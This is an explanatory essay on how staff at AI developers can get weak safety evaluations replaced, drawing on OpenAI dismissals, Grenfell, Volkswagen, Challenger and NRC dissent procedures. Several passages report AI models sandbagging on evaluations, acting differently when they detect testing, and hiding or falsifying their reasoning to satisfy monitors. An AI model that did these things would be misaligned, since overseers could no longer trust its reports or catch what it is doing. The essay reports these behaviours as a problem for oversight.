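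Balesni's proposal matters a good deal for evaluations because a model's written reasoning is one of the few places where a tester can catch it mentioning that it is being tested or deciding to do badly. Research on evaluation awareness shows that this reasoning is an imperfect guide, but testers would have even less to go on without it. Of all the public cases, this one is closest to Ruth's, because Balesni was trying to stop a change that would have weakened many tests at once, rather than complaining about a particular test.

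### Two accounts of the dismissals

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for a leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

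The researchers say the stated reasons were pretexts. Balesni says the company told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says he was told only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he got no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

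All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source for The Information's article, in an open letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees. Greenblatt also denies being the article's source.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement that Financial Express reproduced in full, its research leaders wrote that they had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved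 the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

An outsider can't settle this. OpenAI has published no evidence for the further breach and says it generally keeps employment matters private. Companies can have good legal reasons for that, so its silence is weak evidence of a pretext. The researchers may not know everything the investigators found. Thezvi observes that most outside commentators believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record, which includes the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. OpenAI accused him of a leak, but he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI had really fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

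Both versions may be partly true. The researchers could have broken a rule that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI could have punished them for it because they had become a nuisance. Testing this would require knowing how the company treated other employees who used Signal for work or opened an email they shouldn't have. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If OpenAI ignored their use by everyone else, its explanation looks much weaker.

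Balesni had argued with the company's leadership for weeks, on Slack and in person, and neither side claims that those arguments alone led to his dismissal. Both sides agree that the trouble for him and Korbak started with their contact with outsiders, including outsiders the company had invited in. That should slightly reassure Ruth about her memo and make her very careful about METR. SB 53 would probably not protect her if she shared her figures with METR, because an outside evaluator is not among the people it lets her report to. She should get written permission that specifies what she may share and how before she shows her figures to anyone outside the company.

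### What the open letter asked for and what followed

The three recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations, but did not ask for their jobs back. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns.

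A dismissal without a published reason can frighten more people than the company intends. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed someone for sending design documents to a competitor, other staff would have known what to avoid. When staff have to guess the offence, careful people avoid anything that might have been the reason, including things the company wants them to do.

OpenAI's leaders replied that they agreed with the recommendations. Thezvi responded that the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it, so the test was what it did next. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. Balesni had feared that the dismissals would end OpenAI's relationship with METR, but they did not. However, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings, so the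 outside evaluators still could not publish everything they found.

Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. It told employees they should share information with METR, except in certain categories, including the design of its models. This is the kind of clear rule the three had requested from OpenAI. An Anthropic evaluator who wants to show METR a poor test now has much less to fear, but she may not discuss model designs, the subject Balesni most wanted outsiders to know about.

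### David Robinson's decision to leave

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Having helped write this evaluation mandate, he had a better chance than most of getting it changed, but he resigned instead of staying to argue. In an essay published in early October, he criticised the company's culture and called for stricter safety measures, like those in the nuclear industry, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

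Robinson's argument is mainly about culture and how strict the whole system should be, so it covers the tests without singling one out. It is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve a mandate from the inside, but it is one man's judgement, and colleagues who stayed may have been just as well informed and judged differently. Leaving let him argue in public for standards that no company would adopt alone. He also gave up his say in the next version of the framework, and OpenAI could replace him with someone easier to satisfy.

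Coxon's resignation may make quitting look more effective than it usually is, because he left days after a frightening report, when journalists and lawmakers were already paying attention. If Ruth resigned in a quiet month over a test that nobody had heard of, she might get a few sympathetic messages without changing the test.

### Fears about unreleased models

By late November, staff had doubts about whole models as well as particular practices. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers would find a fix, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared that executives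 would put profit ahead of safety.

Mills's anonymous sources say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, the harm Balesni warned about has partly occurred, and testers can't be sure that a model's reassuring explanation describes what it did. Neither company has published the transcripts that would let others check these claims.

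An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work. Neither company said whether staff objections had led to these steps.

The employees had more success getting politicians' attention. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said the public deserved to hear directly from them, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to delay action until the following year. Neither statement changes a test, but a hearing would let staff present their evidence to people with authority over the rules.

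### Objections that may have worked

No public account seems to describe a developer replacing a test for a dangerous ability because an employee objected to it, though several cases come close.

OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after its own staff audited the benchmark. They treated its faults as an ordinary research problem, and nobody had to defy the company. That is encouraging for Ruth, who could present her ten models in much the same way. Unlike dropping a public coding benchmark, though, her request would probably delay a launch and suggest that a released model was dangerous.

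OpenAI also delayed the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The public knows only that the release was late. Somebody inside the company must have argued for the delay, perhaps against colleagues who wanted to go ahead. If so, this was a successful internal challenge of the kind Ruth is considering. It is equally possible that everyone readily supported the delay once they saw the test results.

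By November, Altman was promoting a plan by his chief scientist, Pachocki, for industry-wide limits on AI development, calling it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Pachocki had been in the Slack channel where Balesni shared Greenblatt's draft, and had publicly worried about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Balesni may have influenced him, or Pachocki may have held these views all along. An employee who loses his job may therefore never find out whether he partly persuaded the company.

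AIWI looked at six publicly named whistleblowers from technology companies. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and in every case the company changed something. One was Timnit Gebru, who raised concerns about research on AI ethics at Google. Her manager had approved a paper, but executives blocked its publication and the company pushed her out. AIWI says her case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit.

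We can infer little about Ruth's chances from the fact that all six cases led to some form of change. The sample favours well-known cases, as Beri and Baker's did. "Some form of change" is also an easy standard to meet, since a company can set up a new unit and keep the practice that the employee objected to. And because all six cases involved going outside the company, they don't show how often an internal objection is enough.

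Objections succeeded more clearly in 2024, when OpenAI backed down over its exit agreements. However, it did so after press reports, and the dispute was about contracts rather than tests.

### Why quiet successes stay out of the record

Suppose Ruth's memo works, and the head of research delays the launch by six weeks while her team builds a better test. Ruth has no grievance to take to a journalist, and her confidentiality agreement stops her from describing the old test anyway. The company doesn't want to announce that it had been relying on a test that missed four in ten dangerous models. If it amends its framework, it doesn't have to say in the justification it publishes under SB 53 that an employee prompted the change. A year later, the only trace might be a sentence about improved cyber evaluations.

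Outsiders also won't hear about an objection that fails quietly, for example if the head of research ignores the memo and Ruth lets the matter drop. The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported case of whistleblowing or retaliation at OpenAI between its summer 2025 review and that November. The lack of reports could mean that managers were listening well or that staff were keeping their doubts to themselves.

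The dismissals at OpenAI are good evidence that objecting can lead to dismissal, or at least appear to, but they don't show how often it does. Suppose evaluators at a company send a hundred memos about poor tests in a year. At a good company, managers fix the problem in sixty cases, reject or ignore thirty-nine, and dismiss one evaluator. At a bad company, they fix five, ignore ninety-four, and dismiss one evaluator. Newspaper readers hear about one dismissal in each case and could easily conclude that both companies treat critics equally badly.

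### The figures companies could publish

AIWI asks companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, what changed as a result, how many people complained of retaliation, and what share of those who made reports have since left. It also wants them to survey staff about whether they know and trust the reporting system. None of the major AI companies publishes such figures, but AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

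SB 53 already requires large developers in California to prepare quarterly summaries of anonymous reports. They could publish the totals without revealing who reported or what a test misses. Staff who distrust a channel don't use it, so a low total would be hard to interpret without the survey.

These figures would still leave out most of what evaluators do. Ruth's memo to the owner of the test isn't a formal report, and neither were the emails to OpenAI's executives or Balesni's Slack posts. To know how well it handles such objections, a company would have to log written challenges to its evaluations. For each one, it could record the test in question, how long the author waited for an answer, whether the answer dealt with the objection, and whether the test or the release date changed.

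The log should also record whether the person who objected still works there a year later, compared with colleagues in similar jobs. AI staff change employers often, so a departure proves nothing by itself. If 20% of those who objected had left after a year and 18% of the others had too, Ruth could worry a little less. If 45% of those who objected had left, she would have good reason to worry, even if the company had never formally dismissed anyone for objecting. With only a handful of objections a year, the company would need to combine several years of data to make the comparison meaningful and to publish the result without identifying people.

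A company that counts how many staff objections it has resolved will be tempted to overstate the number. It might count a memo as resolved just because somebody replied to it. An outside evaluator already working inside the company could read a random sample of the objections and answers and report how many had received a proper response, without publishing anything about the tests themselves.

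## What makes internal challenge work in other industries

AI companies have published too little to show when an internal objection leads to a better test. Other industries have left a fuller record, usually because investigators read internal memos after a serious failure. In two of these industries, officials kept a weak test for years after specialists had measured how weak it was.

### The fire test behind Grenfell Tower

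In June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the exterior cladding and killed 72 people. The panels had thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The government's fire guidance for England accepted panels on tall buildings if their surface had a Class 0 rating, which was based on two small-scale laboratory tests. A plastic-cored panel could get the rating because the aluminium protected the core throughout the tests.

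Class 0 was a weak mandate in much the same way as Ruth's hacking test, since a builder could meet it with a panel that would carry fire up a whole tower. The match isn't perfect, because the law also required walls to resist the spread of fire adequately, and the public inquiry found that Grenfell's did not. The inquiry also found that the manufacturer had concealed how badly the panels burned in the form used on the tower. But many people in the building trade treated a Class 0 rating as proof that a panel was suitable.

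Specialists had long doubted this. In 1999, after a fatal fire in a Scottish tower block, a House of Commons committee recommended that cladding on tall buildings either be non-combustible or pass a full-scale fire test. The government introduced a full-scale test but kept Class 0 as another way to comply. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing organisation, then examined eleven cladding products for the government, and seven failed, according to The Independent. BRE reported in September 2002 that an aluminium product had met Class 0 but was "one of the worst performing products" in larger tests, and added that these issues "may require further consideration".

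The government didn't publish the report at the time, and Class 0 stayed in the guidance. Brian Martin, who later became the official in day-to-day charge of that guidance, told the inquiry, "It sounds awful, but I think it just got missed."

In the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Module 6 Written Opening Submissions*, lawyers for some of the bereaved and survivors argued that scientists knew of dangers from aluminium cladding as early as the 1960s, and that deregulation from the mid-1980s had loosened the definition of Class 0. The inquiry's own final report, published in September 2024, concluded that by 2016 the government department responsible was well aware of the risks and had failed to act on them.

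Cladding specialists raised plastic-cored panels with Martin at a meeting in 2014, and he agreed that the guidance needed clarifying, but the clarification never appeared. The inquiry found that he hadn't told more senior officials about the risks, and that they had given him too much freedom and too little supervision. Ministers wanted fewer regulations, which made it a bad time to propose a stricter one. The government banned combustible cladding on new tall blocks of flats in December 2018, but didn't withdraw Class 0 from the guidance until March 2025.

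The specialists had good evidence and gave it to the right department, but it got no further than people who lacked either the authority to change the rule or the will to ask for a change. BRE's wording probably didn't help, because an official who reads that an issue "may require further consideration" can reasonably put it aside until next year. Ruth's memo can be mild, but it should state plainly that the company should stop relying on the test, or give the date on which the company should decide whether to stop.

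### The diesel test and the road

European regulators used to measure a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the wheels on rollers. The car followed a fixed pattern of speeds for about 20 minutes, accelerating gently and averaging 34 km/h. For diesel cars, the limit on nitrogen oxides, gases that harm the lungs, fell from 0.50 grams per kilometre in 2000 to 0.18 in 2009, so according to these tests diesels had become much cleaner.

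Scientists at the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre fitted portable analysers to twelve vehicles and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2011, the diesels emitted an average of 0.93 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Diesels built to the newest standard averaged 0.62 grams, more than three times their limit.

Much of this gap was lawful or arguably lawful, because the limit applied in the laboratory and carmakers had designed their engines to meet it there. Volkswagen broke the law by using software that detected the laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust fully only while the test was running. AI models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation create a similar problem, although Volkswagen's engineers programmed the difference deliberately.

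The Commission set up a working group on a road test in January 2011. Two years later the environment commissioner, Janez Potočnik, warned the industry commissioner in writing that carmakers were tailoring cars to the laboratory cycle. He was about as senior as an internal objector could be, but the timetable hardly changed. Then researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on American roads and reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted up to 35 times the US limit. Regulators in California and Washington refused to approve the company's 2016 models until it explained the results, and Volkswagen confessed in September 2015.

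EU governments agreed on road limits the following month. The limits applied to new models from September 2017 and to every new car from September 2019, and at first they allowed a car to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. A binding road test therefore took effect more than six years after the measurements were published, and it took more than eight years to cover all new cars.

The diesel scientists had a great advantage over BRE, because the equipment that exposed the old test's flaws could also be used for the new one. They still had to wait, partly because some of the governments voting on the change had large car industries to protect. The scandal probably hastened the vote and made it harder to abandon, but officials could act within weeks only because the working group had already spent four years on the details of the road test.

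### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of January 27, 1986, Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers at Thiokol told NASA in a conference call not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas inside the joints of each booster rocket, and the engineers feared that cold would make the O-rings too stiff to seal. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at any earlier launch. The forecast was below freezing.

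NASA's managers criticized the data, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its objection. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. Ruth's company could bypass her refusal just as easily.

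Lund later told the presidential commission that Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to show that they weren't. They couldn't, because nobody had ever launched a shuttle in such cold.

The burden of proof can also decide Ruth's case, even though the evidence stays the same. If the company must show that its test catches at least 90% of dangerous models before relying on a pass, her ten results would stop the release, because they suggest a figure of 88% at best. If she must show that the new model is dangerous, the release would go ahead, because on her own figures a model that passes has only about a 4.5% chance of being dangerous.

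The engineers also weakened their argument by discussing the temperatures of only the flights with damaged seals. One of those flights had launched at 75°F, so NASA's managers saw no clear pattern. The commission later added the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If cold made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest launches would be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. Ruth should likewise include the models that the test flagged as well as those it missed.

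Better charts might not have been enough. Boisjoly had warned Thiokol in a memo six months earlier that a failed seal could cost lives. The company set up a team to work on the seals but gave it little support. The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected, because the managers on the call didn't tell them.

### Research on reporting and silence

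Case histories of disasters can't show how often speaking up works. To address that question, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied more than a million reports that employees of roughly a thousand US companies had made through internal reporting systems. An increase of one standard deviation in the use of these systems, roughly the step from an average company to one with more reports than five in six others, was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and about 20% less paid in settlements.

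The reports may have let managers fix problems before anybody sued. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies both encourage reports and give people fewer reasons to sue, and statistical controls can't fully rule this out. Most reports to such systems concern matters like harassment or favouritism, so the study provides little evidence about technical tests. It does suggest that executives shouldn't be reassured by a reporting channel that nobody uses.

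Janet Near and Marcia Miceli (1995) defined effective whistleblowing as ending the wrongful practice at least partly because of the report and within a reasonable time. Their model groups the influences on effectiveness into five sets: the whistleblower, the person who receives the complaint, the wrongdoer, the wrongdoing and the organisation. They expected a credible and powerful objector to succeed more often, and an organisation to resist more when it depends on the practice. On this model, Ruth's signature improves her chance of success, but the launch date makes resistance more likely. These are predictions drawn from theories of power, not findings, though they fit the diesel case well.

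Many employees never voice their objections. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 people in several industries, and 34 of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to raise an important problem with a boss. Twelve feared that people would see them as troublemakers or think badly of them, eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking up would be pointless, and nine feared punishment. The sample is small and doesn't represent workers in general, but the answers suggest that a ban on retaliation would address only some of the reasons for silence.

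James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) identified beliefs that keep people quiet even under managers who have done nothing to discourage them. Two are that you shouldn't speak up without solid data or a solution, and that you shouldn't go over your boss's head. Some caution is justified. Ethan Burris (2012) found that managers tended to rate employees who challenged existing practice as worse performers than those who supported it, and were less likely to back their ideas.

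### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, has a formal procedure for its own staff to contest one of its established positions. It calls such an objection a differing professional opinion, or DPO. Under the directive that NRC (2023) issued, the procedure had seven steps:

1. The employee discussed the problem with her managers, unless circumstances prevented it.
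2. If that failed, she filed a form describing the agency's position, her own view, the likely consequences if the agency rejected it, and her proposed alternatives. She also rated the urgency and safety significance of the issue, and she could nominate reviewers.
3. A programme manager checked within 10 business days whether the objection qualified, and could spend 10 more seeking an informal settlement.
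4. The agency set up a panel, normally of three people, including one of her nominees if she had named any. The chair could not be her supervisor or her supervisor's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel had helped to form the disputed position.
5. The panel agreed with her on a summary of the issues and investigated them, without regard to her motives or qualifications. It aimed to report within 75 business days.
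6. A senior manager aimed to decide within 30 business days of the report, and had to give her written reasons that an independent reader could understand.
7. She then had 15 business days to appeal to the agency's chief executive or, for some offices, to the commissioners. They aimed to answer within 77.

The agency aimed to reach a decision within 135 business days, about six months. An employee who used all the time allowed for an appeal could wait more than ten months. She prepared her case during working hours and could ask the agency to consider publishing the file afterwards. If she lost, she had to do any work that followed from the decision, but she kept her right to take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress.

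Staff who object to a draft use a separate procedure called non-concurrence. If Ruth's company had a similar scheme, she could use a DPO to contest the framework's choice of hacking test, and a non-concurrence to contest a particular release before anyone approved it.

The NRC's procedure is only partly independent. The panel comes mostly from outside the dispute, but its report isn't binding, and the manager who decides normally runs the office that produced the disputed document. But the manager has to explain the decision in writing to someone who has read the panel's report, which makes it harder to dismiss a strong objection with a weak answer.

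### What reviews of the procedure found

Reviews of the DPO programme describe people's opinions of it much better than its effects. NRC (2014) surveyed the twelve people who had filed a DPO and still worked at the agency. Nine replied, and all said management had heard their views. Eight thought the panel was knowledgeable, independent and thorough. But the survey couldn't reach anyone who had left, and people who felt badly treated are more likely to leave.

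A separate survey of staff who had raised objections was much more negative, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). About three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities and a quarter thought they had lost a promotion. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The inspector general substantiated several of the claims about reviews, according to the article. According to a more cautious internal study in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), the inspector general confirmed that some objectors' scores fell in the next rating period but couldn't establish that the objection was the reason.

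In a 2015 survey of the whole staff, reported in the same study, about 62% were willing to use the formal procedures and about 15% were not. Of those unwilling, 82% feared negative consequences, so fear deterred roughly one employee in eight. The share who thought it safe to speak up at the agency had risen from 45% in 1998 to 77%, though most of the rise came before 2009. The study concluded that its data didn't show pervasive reprisal, but that the belief in reprisal could silence people whether or not it was true.

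*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) gathered more than 400 concerns about the agency's objection procedures from interviews, comments and earlier reviews. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the procedures led to good decisions, while the managers who ruled on the objections mostly complained about how much staff time the procedures took. The agency's tracking data confirmed that the procedures were slow, but didn't cover the other concerns. Harrison also found wide agreement that the agency should keep the procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason, but Ruth wants a different test as well as a hearing.

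The process was already being criticised as slow in 2000, when the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found long-standing weaknesses and objections that had stayed open for years. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, a post for an advocacy group, describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where an emergency generator exploded. The plant's licence let the reactor run for 10 days without the generator, and the NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62. Staff filed DPOs against the approvals, but even a ruling that met the target of 135 business days would have come months after the 62 days ended.

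In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target time for resolving a differing professional opinion (DPO) to between 11 and 21 business days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). It did so partly because Congress had told it to keep the effect of dissent on schedules in proportion to the safety issue at stake. Faster rulings could help objectors by arriving before the disputed decision takes effect, when they can still change it, but a panel with three weeks may do little more than read the file. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

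### The conditions the evidence supports

No study has tested which features of an internal objection get a weak safety test replaced, and the cases above leave out tests that managers quietly fixed. The grades below therefore compare the conditions with one another, and even a grade of "fairly strong" is well short of proof.

| Condition | What it would mean for Ruth | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
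| A recipient with power to revise the test | The memo reaches the head of research, not just the test's owner | Fairly strong |
| An outside route if the company refuses | She can take her figures to a regulator in confidence | Moderate |
| Specific evidence | She shows results for all ten models | Moderate |
| Review independent of the release schedule | The reviewers gain nothing from an early launch | Moderate |
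| A written answer by a deadline | She gets reasons before the release | Limited |
| A proposed replacement test | She offers a better test or a way to build one | Limited |
| Several signatories | Senior colleagues sign the memo too | Weak |

The evidence is clearest that the recipient of a challenge matters, because this appears in all three histories. Martin didn't pass on the warnings about cladding, NASA's managers didn't pass on the engineers' objection, and the diesel scientists needed votes from governments that had reasons to delay. Near and Miceli's model predicts the same thing. If Ruth's memo goes to someone who can only forward it, she should ask who will make the decision and send that person a copy.

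Outside pressure mattered in the diesel case, where American regulators could withhold approval from Volkswagen's next models. OpenAI also backed down over its exit agreements after press reports, and most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample eventually went outside their organisations. These are mainly famous cases, though. An outside route might help even if nobody uses it, because a manager who knows that Ruth can lawfully go to a regulator has a good reason to answer her properly.

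Specific evidence seems close to necessary for internal challenge to work, but it clearly isn't sufficient. Thiokol's engineers might have done better if they had put all 24 flights on one chart. BRE had a precise result, but it went unused for years.

The case for independent review rests mainly on Challenger, where the people weighing the objection were also under pressure to launch. NRC staff's favourable answers about their panels add a little support, but nine replies are weak evidence. Reviewers who are independent of the schedule also need the power to hold the release. Otherwise, a panel that takes six months to report on a model the company launches in three weeks can't affect the launch.

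Deadlines address a real problem, since the promised clarification on cladding never appeared and some DPOs stayed open for years. But a manager can meet a deadline with an empty refusal. The NRC's requirement to give reasons an outsider can follow probably matters more than the deadline, though nobody seems to have compared objections that received such reasons with objections that didn't.

A replacement test gives officials something to adopt, as the portable analysers did, but it must displace the old test. Britain had a full-scale fire test for years, and builders could still choose Class 0. A company would also be wrong to ignore objections that come without a replacement. Detert and Edmondson's work suggests that many people already keep quiet because they have no solution, and a tester can know that a test misses dangerous models without knowing how to build a better test.

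The evidence for having several signatories comes mostly from laboratory experiments. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines while everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer. When one other person answered correctly, participants gave in to the majority only about a quarter as often. Allies may therefore help a doubtful colleague speak, but managers can still overrule them, as they did when several Thiokol engineers opposed the launch. Several signatures would still make it harder for the company to punish Ruth alone.

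### Where the comparison with AI developers is poor

AI companies replace their models much faster than builders replace cladding or carmakers replace engines. Under the NRC's old target, Ruth would have waited six months for a first decision. By then, her company might have released another model and the hacking test might be out of date. The NRC's new target of two to four weeks suits an AI company better. But under the EU code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most evaluations, so a panel that met the NRC's new target could check Ruth's existing results but might not have time to run many new tests.

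AI evaluators also lack a settled standard to appeal to. The diesel scientists could compare grams per kilometre in the laboratory with grams per kilometre on the road, against a limit that everyone accepted. There is no agreed unit for a model's ability to break into a power company, and a real-world test would be unacceptable because it would mean letting criminals try. Ruth has to rely on slower tests instead, and Hana disputes those too. An objection can therefore remain unresolved, with both sides acting in good faith, much more easily than it could over diesel exhaust.

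Researchers at West Virginia University could obtain the cars they tested without asking Volkswagen, but outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if the developer allows it. Outside testing is therefore a weaker check in AI, especially when done by a university, which can't order the developer to cooperate.

The NRC's staff also work for a public regulator, which doesn't lose customers when a decision takes another month, and their final appeal is to public officials. At an AI company, the final appeal is to executives or a board with a commercial interest in the outcome, so the NRC's procedure would be less impartial unless some of the reviewers came from outside the company.

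*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers bring in outsiders to check whether they follow their own frameworks. It cites research in which employees told outside reviewers about problems they hadn't shared with senior management, but it also warns that staff may censor themselves in front of a reviewer. Like the EU code, it treats a framework's adequacy as a separate question. A compliance reviewer would find nothing to correct at Ruth's company, because it ran the prescribed test correctly, so her memo should go to someone whose instructions cover adequacy.

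In one respect, AI developers have less excuse for delay than the other industries had. A full-scale fire test requires building a section of wall several storeys high and burning it, and a new emissions test took governments years to negotiate. Ruth's company can run an old hacking test and a new one on the same ten models in a few days. If its own framework prescribes the old test, the company can change the framework without asking anyone's permission.
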